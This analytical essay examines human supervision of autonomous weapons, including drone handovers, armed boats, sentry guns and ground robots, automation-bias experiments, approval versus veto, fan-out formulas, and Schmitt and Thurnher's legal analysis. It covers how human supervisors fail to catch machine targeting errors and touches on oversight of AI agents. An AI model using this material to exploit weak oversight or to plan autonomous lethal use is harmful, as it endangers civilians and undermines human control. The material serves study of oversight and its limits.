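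If the first operator approved a target 20 seconds before the transfer, the second takes over a drone that is about to attack an aircraft they have never examined. A designer could let the approval stand, which preserves the chance to attack but gives the second operator only the remaining time to object. Or the approval could lapse, so that the drone holds fire until the second operator approves the target. That seems the better default when the target poses no immediate danger, but it could be a bad one if the target is about to fire on the E-7A. Either way, the second operator needs to know about any live approvals, the weapons left, the areas closed to attack and what the drone will do if it loses its link.

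In an earlier test in June 2025, the E-7A controlled two Ghost Bats at once against a simulated target, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025). Transferring control of two drones means passing on roughly twice as many approvals and restrictions as transferring one, which is a separate issue from how many vehicles one person can supervise.

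### Boats, sentry guns and ground robots

A boat is easier to supervise than an aircraft because it can stop and it moves slowly. If an uncrewed boat moving at 20 metres per second declares a ship as its target from 5 km away, it takes more than four minutes to reach it, whereas the diving munition described earlier left its supervisor 16 seconds.

The effect of a stop command depends on where the explosive is. If an uncrewed boat attacks by ramming with a charge in its bow, switching off the engine in time cancels the attack, so supervising the boat's movement amounts to supervising the weapon. If the boat carries missiles, the same command stops only the boat's movement. A stopped boat still poses risks because it drifts, other ships may hit it, and an enemy may capture it with its weapons aboard.

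A sentry gun fixed to a tower does not move, so the only question for supervision is whether it waits for approval to fire. The usual reasons for letting a weapon fire without approval are weak here. A cable can connect the gun to its operator, which protects the link from radio jamming. People on foot also approach slowly. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes over three minutes to cover 300 metres, long enough for an operator to look through the camera, broadcast a warning and see whether the person turns round or surrenders. Automatic fire would mainly save staff on long, dull watches, which is a much weaker argument for it than a ship having only seconds to defend itself.

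Ukraine's armed ground robots are a contrast to supervised autonomy, because people appear to have controlled them throughout. The Cipher Brief reports that in late 2025 such robots held frontline positions for 45 days in place of infantry. Operators ran them remotely from safe locations, and the robots were reloaded every 48 hours. Ukrainian officials called it a first in modern warfare. The article gives no source for the 45-day figure. It also omits how often the robots fired, how hard the enemy attacked and whether the control links ever failed, so it is unclear whether the robots held out because they were capable or because there was little fighting in the area.

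Even if the claim is accurate, a robot can still leave people with a lot of work. If one operator at a time watched each robot in eight-hour shifts, 45 days (1,080 hours) required 135 shifts and 134 transfers of control per robot, as well as about 22 reloads. At each transfer, the new operator had to learn where friendly soldiers were and what had moved during the previous shift.

A remotely controlled gun also stops firing when its link fails. That protects a civilian or a friendly soldier who walks in front of it, but it could open a gap in the line just as an assault begins. The pressure to let the robot fire by itself would therefore be greatest during an assault, when enemy soldiers, wounded men and people trying to surrender might all be in view. The Cipher Brief proposes keeping a person in the loop for slow decisions with high stakes. Decisions about a robot guarding a trench fit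 that description for most of those 45 days, but an assault may change that within a minute.

| Vehicle | What it did by itself | Who supervised it | Who approved firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Reportedly found the target, planned the intercept and ran the firing sequence | Reportedly a person on the ground | A human operator |
| YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Turned broad orders into manoeuvres | The pilot of an F-22 | Nobody had to, as the combat was simulated |
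| Ghost Bat, December 2025 | Adjusted its position for the shot | An operator aboard an E-7A | The E-7A |
| US Navy target drones, December 2025 | Flew and defended patrol locations | A simulated F/A-18 | Not reported |
| Ukrainian ground robots, late 2025 | Nothing reported | Remote operators | Presumably the same operators |

### Stopping a vehicle in a peacetime trial

In the July missile test, several precautions would have limited the harm even if nobody had been able to stop the drone. The airspace was secluded and there was no real aircraft to hit. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert. New Atlas calls it live, and both may be partly right, because a missile with a working motor can carry a dummy warhead. The Air Force had also prepared for the shot in stages. The drone first carried inert missiles without releasing them, to check how it handled. Engineers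 then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and used a simulated environment to confirm that the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force describing a similar sequence before the YFQ-42A's first shot, in November 2026.

These tests are good evidence that the drones can carry and fire a missile and receive an order to fire, but much weaker evidence about overrides. The published accounts of the July and December shots describe a person approving an attack, but not anyone withdrawing approval once the drone was manoeuvring to fire. An operator also has no reason to hesitate when they know that the target exists only as data or is a drone built to be shot down.

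Trials can include a safety officer whose only task is to stop the vehicle if something looks wrong. Stopping too soon does little harm in a trial, since the team can fly again the next day. A supervisor in combat who stops too soon may lose the drone, the target or the fighter it was protecting, so they have reason to wait for more certainty. They may also be flying an F-22 while supervising the drone. A high rate of successful stops on a range would therefore be an optimistic estimate for combat, unless the person supervising the trial was the one who would do so in war.

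The U.S. Air Force has begun to involve airmen from an operational unit in testing. In an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California, they flew sorties alongside the professional testers, according to the service's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Their involvement should reveal awkward controls and unclear procedures earlier, but the exercise still leaves out an enemy who jams the link, sends decoys or attacks the supervisor's own aircraft.

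In the programme's one well-documented accident, which was unrelated to weapons, a YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026 shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), General Atomics blames an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the autopilot was a new design for this aircraft. The company announced on 21 May that the type was flying again, after a joint review with the Air Force and a software change.

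General Atomics doesn't say whether anyone tried to take over, and an override might have been useless. A hypothetical drone 150 metres up and sinking at 15 metres per second would hit the ground in 10 seconds, and a supervisor may need longer than that to notice the problem, understand it and act. A command to climb or turn may also have to pass through the same autopilot that is using the wrong weight. The fault matters particularly for armed drones because their weight and balance change each time they release a missile, and reusable ones then have to fly home.

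Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", Breaking Defense reported. His argument is reasonable for a fault like this one, which appeared on a test flight, destroyed one uncrewed aircraft and led to a correction before the first production contracts. Test flights are less likely to reveal weak supervision. If a pilot would take 25 seconds to notice a wrong target and has only 20, a trial in which every target is correct won't reveal the problem. Testers would have to place a friendly aircraft among the simulated enemies, without warning the pilot, and time the pilot's response.

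## Experiments on people who supervise autonomous systems

Researchers can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times with different people in a simulator, which is impossible with a real accident. Most experiments on supervision test either whether people notice a machine's errors and act on them, or how many vehicles one person can supervise.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice (for example, by firing at an airliner that software has labelled a fighter), and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Letting an autonomous weapon attack the wrong truck doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the machine did indicate its target and the supervisor accepted it by doing nothing. Algorithm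 aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

### Telling friend from enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple aircraft-recognition task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, practised on five pictures with feedback, and then judged ten more. They had seven or ten seconds for each of the ten and could see only part of the aircraft.

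After most answers, a supposed team member offered a second opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, the rate depended on how much they already knew about AI, which was measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. According to their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index switched 20 per cent of the time, people with a little more background 25 per cent, and people at the top 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.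 If they are right, a soldier who has had a one-day course on AI could be easier to mislead than one who has had none.

The top of that curve is based on only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants, those who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 pictures out of five right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep the guess when an adviser with "extensive testing and training" disagrees. The switching rate therefore shows how much people rely on advice, but not whether they rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence on that. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, about half of the switches between right and wrong answers were improvements among those who knew least about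 AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most.

People who were better at the task switched answers less often after AI advice. The rate was 18 per cent for those who got every practice picture right and more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. The preference for machines was also less general than the term "automation bias" suggests. People followed an algorithm more often than a human when the algorithm was still in testing and the human still in training, but they followed the human more often when both were well tested.

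### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army educates future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. On the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers used a model to estimate that it changed the cadets' answers in 8.3 per cent of them and the public's in 18.2 per cent.

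Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as fully tested, and whether it was a human or an AI made little difference to them. The matched public hardly reacted to either description. Relying more on equipment with a better test record is a good habit for a supervisor, but it didn't help the cadets here because the researchers had randomised the advice regardless of the description. It could also do harm if a manufacturer overstated how well it had tested a weapon.

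Kahn and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets take courses on warfighting and learn to work with AI tools. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 per cent right when practising, against 52 per cent for the public. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex. But the cadets all attended an American military academy, whereas the comparison group came from nine countries and had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft is no harder or easier than it was in 2022. That is true, but the experiment tested how people treat advice from an AI, which may well have changed.

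The cadets' attitudes somewhat support the idea that they have learned caution. They were more excited about AI than the public and more likely to see benefits in it, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. The public clearly leaned toward agreeing.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them better at taking good advice. This finding is probably weaker than it looks. Members of the public received AI advice in about 3,160 rounds, half of them easier ones, and the percentages come from 1,592 trials, so these seem to include people who had the right answer, got the same answer from the AI, and sensibly kept it. If so, the measure counts them as averse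 to algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

The experiment probably makes people look more resistant to error than a weapon's supervisor would be, because participants formed their own judgement before they heard the advice. A supervisor usually sees the target after the software has labelled it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review of research on overseeing AI, points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own.

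The default was also different. Participants who did nothing kept their own answer, so laziness, doubt or slowness protected them from bad advice. The same failings in a supervisor would let a wrong attack go ahead, because the machine's answer stands unless the supervisor intervenes.

The cadets also had little at stake, since they earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. Half of them finished within 12 minutes, so the experiment does not show how people perform hours into an uneventful watch.

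### When errors are rare

Suppose an autonomous weapon makes 1,000 engagements, of which 10 are errors. Its supervisor catches 60 per cent of the errors but wrongly stops 5 per cent of the correct engagements. (These figures are invented.) The supervisor stops 6 errors, lets 4 through, and stops about 50 attacks that should have gone ahead.

Only about one in nine of the roughly 56 interventions is right, so the supervisor stops about eight correct engagements for every mistaken one. A commander who reviewed the interventions could easily conclude that the supervisor was interfering too much and tell them to trust the machine. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how bad each kind of error is. The interventions are well worth making if they prevent strikes on buses and the lost engagements are attacks on trucks that the army can attack tomorrow, but they do much more harm than good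 if they stop the system from shooting down missiles that then hit the ship.

The same supervisor would appear to perform much better in a typical experiment, where errors are more frequent. Horowitz and Kahn's adviser was wrong about half the time because a high error rate reduces the number of trials needed. To observe 100 errors, a researcher needs 200 trials at that rate, but 10,000 if the adviser is wrong once in 100 trials.

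| Supervisor | Errors in 1,000 | Errors let through | Correct engagements stopped | Share of stops that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of rare errors | 10 | 4 | About 50 | 11% |
| Catches 60% of frequent errors | 500 | 200 | 25 | 92% |
| Tired, catches 30% of rare errors | 10 | 7 | About 50 | 6% |

The tired supervisor in the last row may be the most realistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. People who almost never find a mistake have little reason to keep looking for one. This loss of vigilance can cancel out an improvement in the software. For example, if engineers halve the software's errors from 10 to 5, but the share the supervisor catches falls from 60 to 20 per cent, four errors get through both before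 and after the change.

The catch rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a supervisor's judgement, because a nervous supervisor can raise it simply by stopping more attacks. If the supervisor in this example caught 80 per cent of the errors but wrongly stopped 15 per cent of correct engagements, only 2 errors would get through, but almost 150 correct engagements would be stopped. An experiment has to report both the catch rate and the rate of wrongful stops to show whether a supervisor can tell right from wrong targets or just stops many attacks.

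Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a similar decline among people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own. Users who have to keep approving an agent's next step develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. They connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, much like Hawley's about Patriot, that automation erodes the skills its operators need when it fails. Their position paper draws partly on what programmers say about their own work, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that a problem first studied with much older machines persists with modern AI.

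### Approval against veto

Experimenters have compared approval and veto directly in drone simulations, mostly in the 2000s. They call approval (human in the loop) "management by consent" and veto (human on the loop) "management by exception". An operator with a veto has a set time to use it.

Ruff and colleagues (2002) compared both arrangements, approval and veto, with manual control, and had people handle up to four simulated drones. According to a review of such experiments, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), operators who had to approve plans performed better, trusted the system more and had the best ratings for situation awareness, their understanding of what was going on around them. The review doesn't give the size of the differences. A likely reason is that people who have to approve a plan must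 at least turn to it, while people with a veto can be looking at something else when the time to use it runs out.

In a later experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, however, giving operators a veto improved their performance in scheduling and carrying out the main tasks of a mission with several drones. Requiring their approval worked much less well as the workload rose, because each decision had to wait for a busy operator. The two results are compatible if requiring approval helps operators who have time to think but slows down those who don't.

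An experiment's scoring can also favour one arrangement. If a simulation mainly rewards operators for destroying the right targets on time, supervision by veto may score well because the software keeps to the schedule, even if nobody checks its decisions.

Requiring an operator's approval doesn't guarantee that the operator checks the plan either. Dunlap and colleagues (2006) built a human-in-the-loop system in which simulated combat drones proposed targets and routes, and an operator could accept the plan, reject it or suggest another. They tested it with four, six and eight drones. In one experiment, they observed that operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". With more automation, the operators also destroyed more objects that were not targets.

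Cummings and colleagues consider veto more dangerous than approval in war. They think veto suits a nuclear reactor close to an accident, where the automation responds to a known physical problem, better than combat, where an enemy is deliberately creating confusion. They mention the Patriot crews of 2003, who had roughly 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator used to accepting correct proposals would probably do badly under either arrangement with so little time, but an approval system holds fire if the operator fails to respond.

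A navy cannot use any of these drone experiments to estimate how often its own crews would stop a wrong shot. The experiments are also about 20 years old. A modern display might make errors easier to see, and modern software might make them rarer, which could make supervisors less vigilant. The West Point experiment is much newer, but it tested how people take advice, so it does not show whether approval or veto works better with present-day systems.

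### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can handle "fan-out". The formula for it comes from work on ground robots and uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back to that level.

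fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

A drone that works by itself for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4. While it works by itself, the operator has just enough time to attend to three other drones for 30 seconds each.

This leaves no slack at all. The operator has to notice every problem at once, switch instantly from one drone to the next, and never have two drones needing help together. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for the operator:

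fan-out = (neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)) + 1

The fan-out in the example falls to 90 ÷ 45 + 1 = 3 if each interaction begins after a 15-second wait, and to 2 if the operator takes a minute to notice that a drone needs help.

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell consider the second kind of delay the hardest to model because it can last from seconds to minutes. It can happen when operators are overloaded or bored. Giving an operator fewer vehicles shortens the queue, but having too few may make the operator less attentive.

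Even three drones may be too many in the example without waiting, and a cautious planner would assign two. Three drones would keep the operator busy for 90 of every 120 seconds, or 75 per cent of the time, and four would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time.

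To estimate real waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four drones sent to destroy enemy air defences. The drones started with planned routes and targets. The operator watched their progress, changed plans when something unexpected happened and, in some versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. When the researchers included waiting times in their calculations, the predicted number of drones that one person could handle fell by up to 67 per cent.

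The version with a veto is the most relevant to human-on-the-loop supervision. The drones could carry on without a decision from the operator, which should have removed most of the waiting. The predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent, because operators sometimes failed to notice that a drone needed attention. A planner who had expected one person to handle six drones would have to reduce the number to about four. Participants always had four drones, so any figure above that comes from the model rather than from observation. Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as an upper limit.

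### Why the published numbers differ so much

In earlier simulations, one person controlled anywhere from 1 to 12 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues attribute much of this range to differences in which jobs the software had taken over. The most basic job is to keep the aircraft flying, the next is to navigate, and the last is to manage the mission, including the sensors and weapons. A person who has to fly an aircraft by hand has little attention left for its route and almost none for a second aircraft.

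Dixon and colleagues (2005) studied operators who handled both navigation and sensors, and concluded that one person might fully control two drones if the automation was reliable. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found in an experiment that operators could control up to 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the operators dealt only with the mission. Lewis and colleagues (2006) suggested that one person could manage eight munitions searching a wide area, but they assumed that the munitions could detect targets and divide the work among themselves, which munitions in service could not yet do.

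| Experiment | Vehicles per person | What was left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 1, or 2 with reliable automation | Navigation and sensors |
| Ruff and colleagues | Up to 4 tested | Approving or vetoing plans, or manual control |
| Dunlap and colleagues | 4, 6 and 8 tested; design limited to 4 | Accepting or changing targets and routes |
| Cummings and colleagues | About 5, estimated | Managing attacks on air defences |
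| Lewis and colleagues | 8, with assumed automation | Setting high-level goals |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Up to 12 | Managing the mission |

"Control" meant something different in nearly every experiment, so the numbers can't be used to rank operators or designs. For example, a person who assigns tasks to 12 missiles has not necessarily examined 12 targets. In the experiments on attacking air defences, operators with a low workload performed well whatever decision aid they had, but performance got worse when events came faster. The estimate of five drones applies to that mission at that pace.

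The recent test flights described earlier were near the bottom of this range, with one drone for each American fighter pilot and two for the crew of an Australian E-7A.

Fan-out is less useful for deciding how many armed vehicles a person can stop, because it relies on a vehicle's performance visibly dropping when it needs attention. A drone that has mistaken a school bus for a military truck may fly perfectly and report no problem, so its neglect time appears not to have run out even as it dives on the bus.

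Average workload can also be misleading when a check has to fit inside the intervention window. Suppose each of 12 drones declares one target at a random moment in a ten-minute period, and the supervisor needs all of a 15-second window to check it. The supervisor is busy for only three of the ten minutes. But each target has about a 43 per cent chance of being declared within 15 seconds of another, in which case the supervisor cannot finish both checks in time. With four drones, the chance is about 14 per cent. Real targets would overlap more often, because drones that reach the same convoy will tend to find its trucks at about the same time.

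### Remedies

Training is the most popular remedy. The West Point result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test any course, because the researchers did not train some cadets and leave others untrained. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that the content of training matters. General familiarity with AI was associated with more switching at first, while skill at the task itself was associated with less. Practice in recognising difficult aircraft may therefore help an air defence crew more than a lecture on machine learning.

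In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, alert sounds improved operators' performance only on the tasks the sounds were about. Automating one task was more useful, because it also freed attention for the others. Alarms for a weak radio link or low fuel are easy to design, but an alarm for a wrong target is much harder, because software that could recognise the mistake would not have chosen the target. A second sensor or a separate program might catch some of these errors, if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first.

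Explaining a machine's output to people has had mixed results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people examine the output critically and verify it for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A console that displays "military truck, 94 per cent" next to a picture may therefore make a supervisor more confident without making them look more closely.

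An interface could force a closer look by showing the supervisor the picture first, asking what it is, and only then revealing the software's label. The West Point experiment followed the same order. If the extra step took five seconds, a supervisor would have time for it when watching a slow boat, but not in the earlier example of a diving munition, which left one second to spare.

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, a busy operator could spread out the work by pressing a button to request a later attack time. The simulated headquarters almost always agreed to a request made 15 minutes ahead and never to one made at the last moment. Delaying one attack usually changed the drone's arrival times at all its later targets too, which could create another busy period.

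Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation of overseers and training in how to recognise fatigue. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also recommend training, along with attention to design and better procedures, after studying accidents with Tesla cars, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences. These proposals are sensible, but they are based on accidents and other kinds of work, and may not have the same effect on a missile crew. Rotation, for instance, keeps people fresh but adds handovers, when a new supervisor knows least about what is happening.

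An armed service could also insert simulated wrong targets during ordinary watches and record how many the crew stopped. This would measure how often trained people catch wrong targets on their own equipment, and crews who expected an occasional test would have a reason to keep checking. It would be risky on a ship that might come under real attack, because a sailor who suspected a test could hold fire on a real missile.

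## Schmitt and Thurnher's legal analysis

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), an article in the Harvard National Security Journal, makes the best-known argument that autonomous weapons can be lawful without a human supervisor. Michael Schmitt chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, and Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army lieutenant colonel, taught there. They gave their own views, not the Pentagon's. They were replying to Human Rights Watch, which wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons because of the danger to civilians and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable.

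Schmitt and Thurnher had each already written on the subject alone. In January 2013, Thurnher (2013) set out the relevant rules in a few pages in *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Schmitt (2013) then answered the call for a ban point by point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Their joint article, published in May 2013, reuses much of Schmitt's text but adds a discussion of human judgement that neither had offered before. An international coalition against these weapons, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had started work that April, according to *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

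Schmitt and Thurnher spend little time on supervised weapons because, on their reading, nobody had proposed banning them. They give Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome as examples, and write that "the only substantive distinction" between these and fully autonomous weapons is that a person who can override the system "carefully monitors" it. On this view, the software works the same way in both cases, so most of their analysis of fully autonomous weapons should also apply to a supervised weapon whenever its supervisor is distracted, loses contact with it or has too little time to intervene.

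Schmitt and Thurnher do not explain how careful the monitoring has to be, though the distinction depends on it. Patriot is an awkward example, because its poorly trained crews had shot down two friendly aircraft ten years earlier. The article does not discuss those accidents.

### Why they expected armies to drop human approval

Schmitt and Thurnher predicted that the United States would eventually stop requiring a person to approve each lethal attack, for three practical reasons. First, remotely controlled drones need many people, and the article cites an estimate of at least 55 for a single Predator, an American armed drone. Second, an enemy can disable such a drone by jamming its satellite link or attacking it with malware. Third, combat may become too fast for people to follow, and an army without fully autonomous weapons would then "inevitably" lose the initiative to one that had them.

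The argument about jamming has held up best, as Russia's removal of the modem from its V2U drones suggests. The staffing argument is weaker than the figure of 55 suggests, because that count includes intelligence analysts and technicians, and technicians would still have to repair the aircraft if software chose the targets. The speed argument is strong for a ship under missile attack but poor for a sentry gun watching people approach on foot.

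Jamming, fast engagements and staffing costs are also reasons to do without a supervisor. A jammer that blocks an approval blocks a veto too, a fast engagement leaves no time to intervene, and a supervisor has to be paid and trained like any other operator. If Schmitt and Thurnher were right about where these pressures lead, human-on-the-loop supervision would more often be a step toward unsupervised weapons than a lasting compromise.

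Schmitt and Thurnher also wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had "left the drawing board". That is hard to reconcile with the Israeli Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon that was about two decades old by then. The claim matters because they opposed a ban partly on the grounds that it would be premature.

### Weapons that are unlawful in themselves

The article's main legal complaint is that Human Rights Watch confused whether a weapon is lawful at all with whether a particular use of it is lawful. A rifle is a lawful weapon, even though a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it commits a crime. A biological weapon is unlawful even if an army uses it only against enemy troops. Thurnher calls the rules on the weapon itself weapons law and the rules on its use targeting law, and an attack has to comply with both.

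Most of the rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it, but Schmitt and Thurnher treat most of the relevant rules as customary law, which also binds countries that have not joined the treaty.

Under these rules, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries to combatants that serve no military purpose. Thurnher's example is a warhead filled with glass, which would make wounds harder to treat. The rule concerns the injuries a weapon causes, not how it selects targets, so an autonomous drone carrying such a warhead would be unlawful because of the warhead.

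A weapon is also unlawful if nobody can direct it at a lawful target, so that it is as likely to hit civilians as soldiers. This rule gave critics their most promising argument, since they doubted that software could tell civilians from soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher answer with the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could have fired them lawfully at troops in open desert, so the missile itself was a lawful weapon.

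By the same reasoning, they argue, even an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers at all is lawful in itself if there is somewhere to use it without endangering civilians. They suggest using it against tanks in a remote desert, or launching it from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. The weapon must stay within that area, either because it can't fly further or because it has a programmed boundary. It should arguably have a time limit too, since few places stay empty of civilians for long.

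The remaining ground is that the attacker can't control the weapon's effects. The standard example is a disease that infects enemy soldiers and then spreads. Schmitt and Thurnher add an autonomous cyber weapon whose malware is likely to spread from military networks to civilian ones and cause injury or physical damage there.

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that few weapons would fail these tests, which judge a weapon by its intended use. An autonomous weapon meant for killing soldiers in cities must be able to tell them from civilians, or it is unlawful in itself. The same machine with the same software would pass if its maker intended it for uninhabited desert. The tests give little protection, since Iraq fired Scuds at cities even though the missile had passed as a weapon.

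Schmitt and Thurnher also think the critics underestimate the technology. Sensors can measure an object's shape, speed and material, detect its radio signals and observe it for a long time before an attack. They add that a machine may not be held to a higher legal standard than a weapon with a human operator. Soldiers disguised as civilians have fooled human opponents for centuries. Pilots fire at aircraft too distant to see, with no chance to judge anyone's intentions. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

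The comparison with human operators is fair. The Black Hawk and Iran Air 655 cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but they don't show whether software would make fewer. When a sensor detects a man carrying a rifle, that doesn't establish whether he is a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep.

### What a legal review examines

Additional Protocol I requires countries that develop or acquire a new weapon to conduct a weapons review, which determines whether the law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher believe that customary law requires every country to conduct a review before using a new weapon, and that any significant modification requires another. Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon would need engineers' help to understand how reliable it is and how its makers tested it.

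Under the US Air Force checklist that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, reviewers ask whether any specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. Reviewers consider only the weapon's normal, intended use. They generally leave out the risk to civilians in a particular attack and the steps an attacker could take to reduce it, because both depend on the circumstances.

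A review of this kind could approve a supervised weapon whose stop command always arrives too late, if the weapon would also be lawful without a supervisor. Schmitt and Thurnher don't mention this case, but it follows from their account of what a review covers. They doubt that reviews will do much to restrict autonomous weapons as a class.

Human Rights Watch also wanted reviewers to apply the Martens clause. The clause dates from an 1899 treaty and keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Schmitt and Thurnher read it as a way of filling gaps in the law, and think that later treaties and customs have left very few. They also reject the claim that autonomous weapons would violate military necessity. In their view, military necessity is a principle that underlies the whole law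 of armed conflict and does not create a separate test for weapons.

### Rules for each attack

A lawful weapon still has to be used lawfully, and most of the restrictions in the article come from the rules on individual attacks.

**Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker can break the rule by not using equipment that the weapon already has. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine a system that can tell military aircraft from civil ones. If its users leave the necessary sensors off in airspace where airliners might be flying, the attack is unlawful, even if it hits a military aircraft.

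**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker reasonably expects beforehand. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but fifteen people die, the question is whether five deaths would have been excessive.

Schmitt and Thurnher see no great obstacle to having software estimate civilian harm. American forces already use a standard method that accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the likelihood that people are in nearby buildings and what those buildings are made of. The result determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, but whether the attack is proportionate also depends on what it would achieve, which the method doesn't estimate.

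Judging a target's value is much harder to automate because that value changes with the situation. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. A tank firing on friendly troops is a more valuable target than one far behind the lines. Schmitt and Thurnher did not expect machines to make such judgements soon, so they propose that people set a limit in advance. For example, the weapon might be programmed not to attack a tank if the attack is expected to harm more than a certain number of civilians. They think a limit of one civilian for a tank would generally be reasonable during intense fighting.

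A limit like this applies to each attack separately. If a commander sends the weapon against ten tanks with a limit of one civilian death per attack, it could kill ten civilians without exceeding the limit. The commander has to decide before launch whether that total is acceptable. Schmitt and Thurnher hold commanders responsible for judging the attacks that will follow from a launch, but they don't explain how separate limits add up.

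Schmitt had taken a stricter position in his own reply a few months earlier, writing that the limits "would have to be adjustable by human operators" to suit the phase of the war and the area. The joint article accepts a limit that nobody can change, as long as it is very conservative. If even that limit would be too high for the situation, the commander must not launch the weapon. Neither position requires a link to the weapon in flight, because an operator could adjust the limit before launch. But the joint article makes it easier to justify a weapon that cannot receive new instructions.

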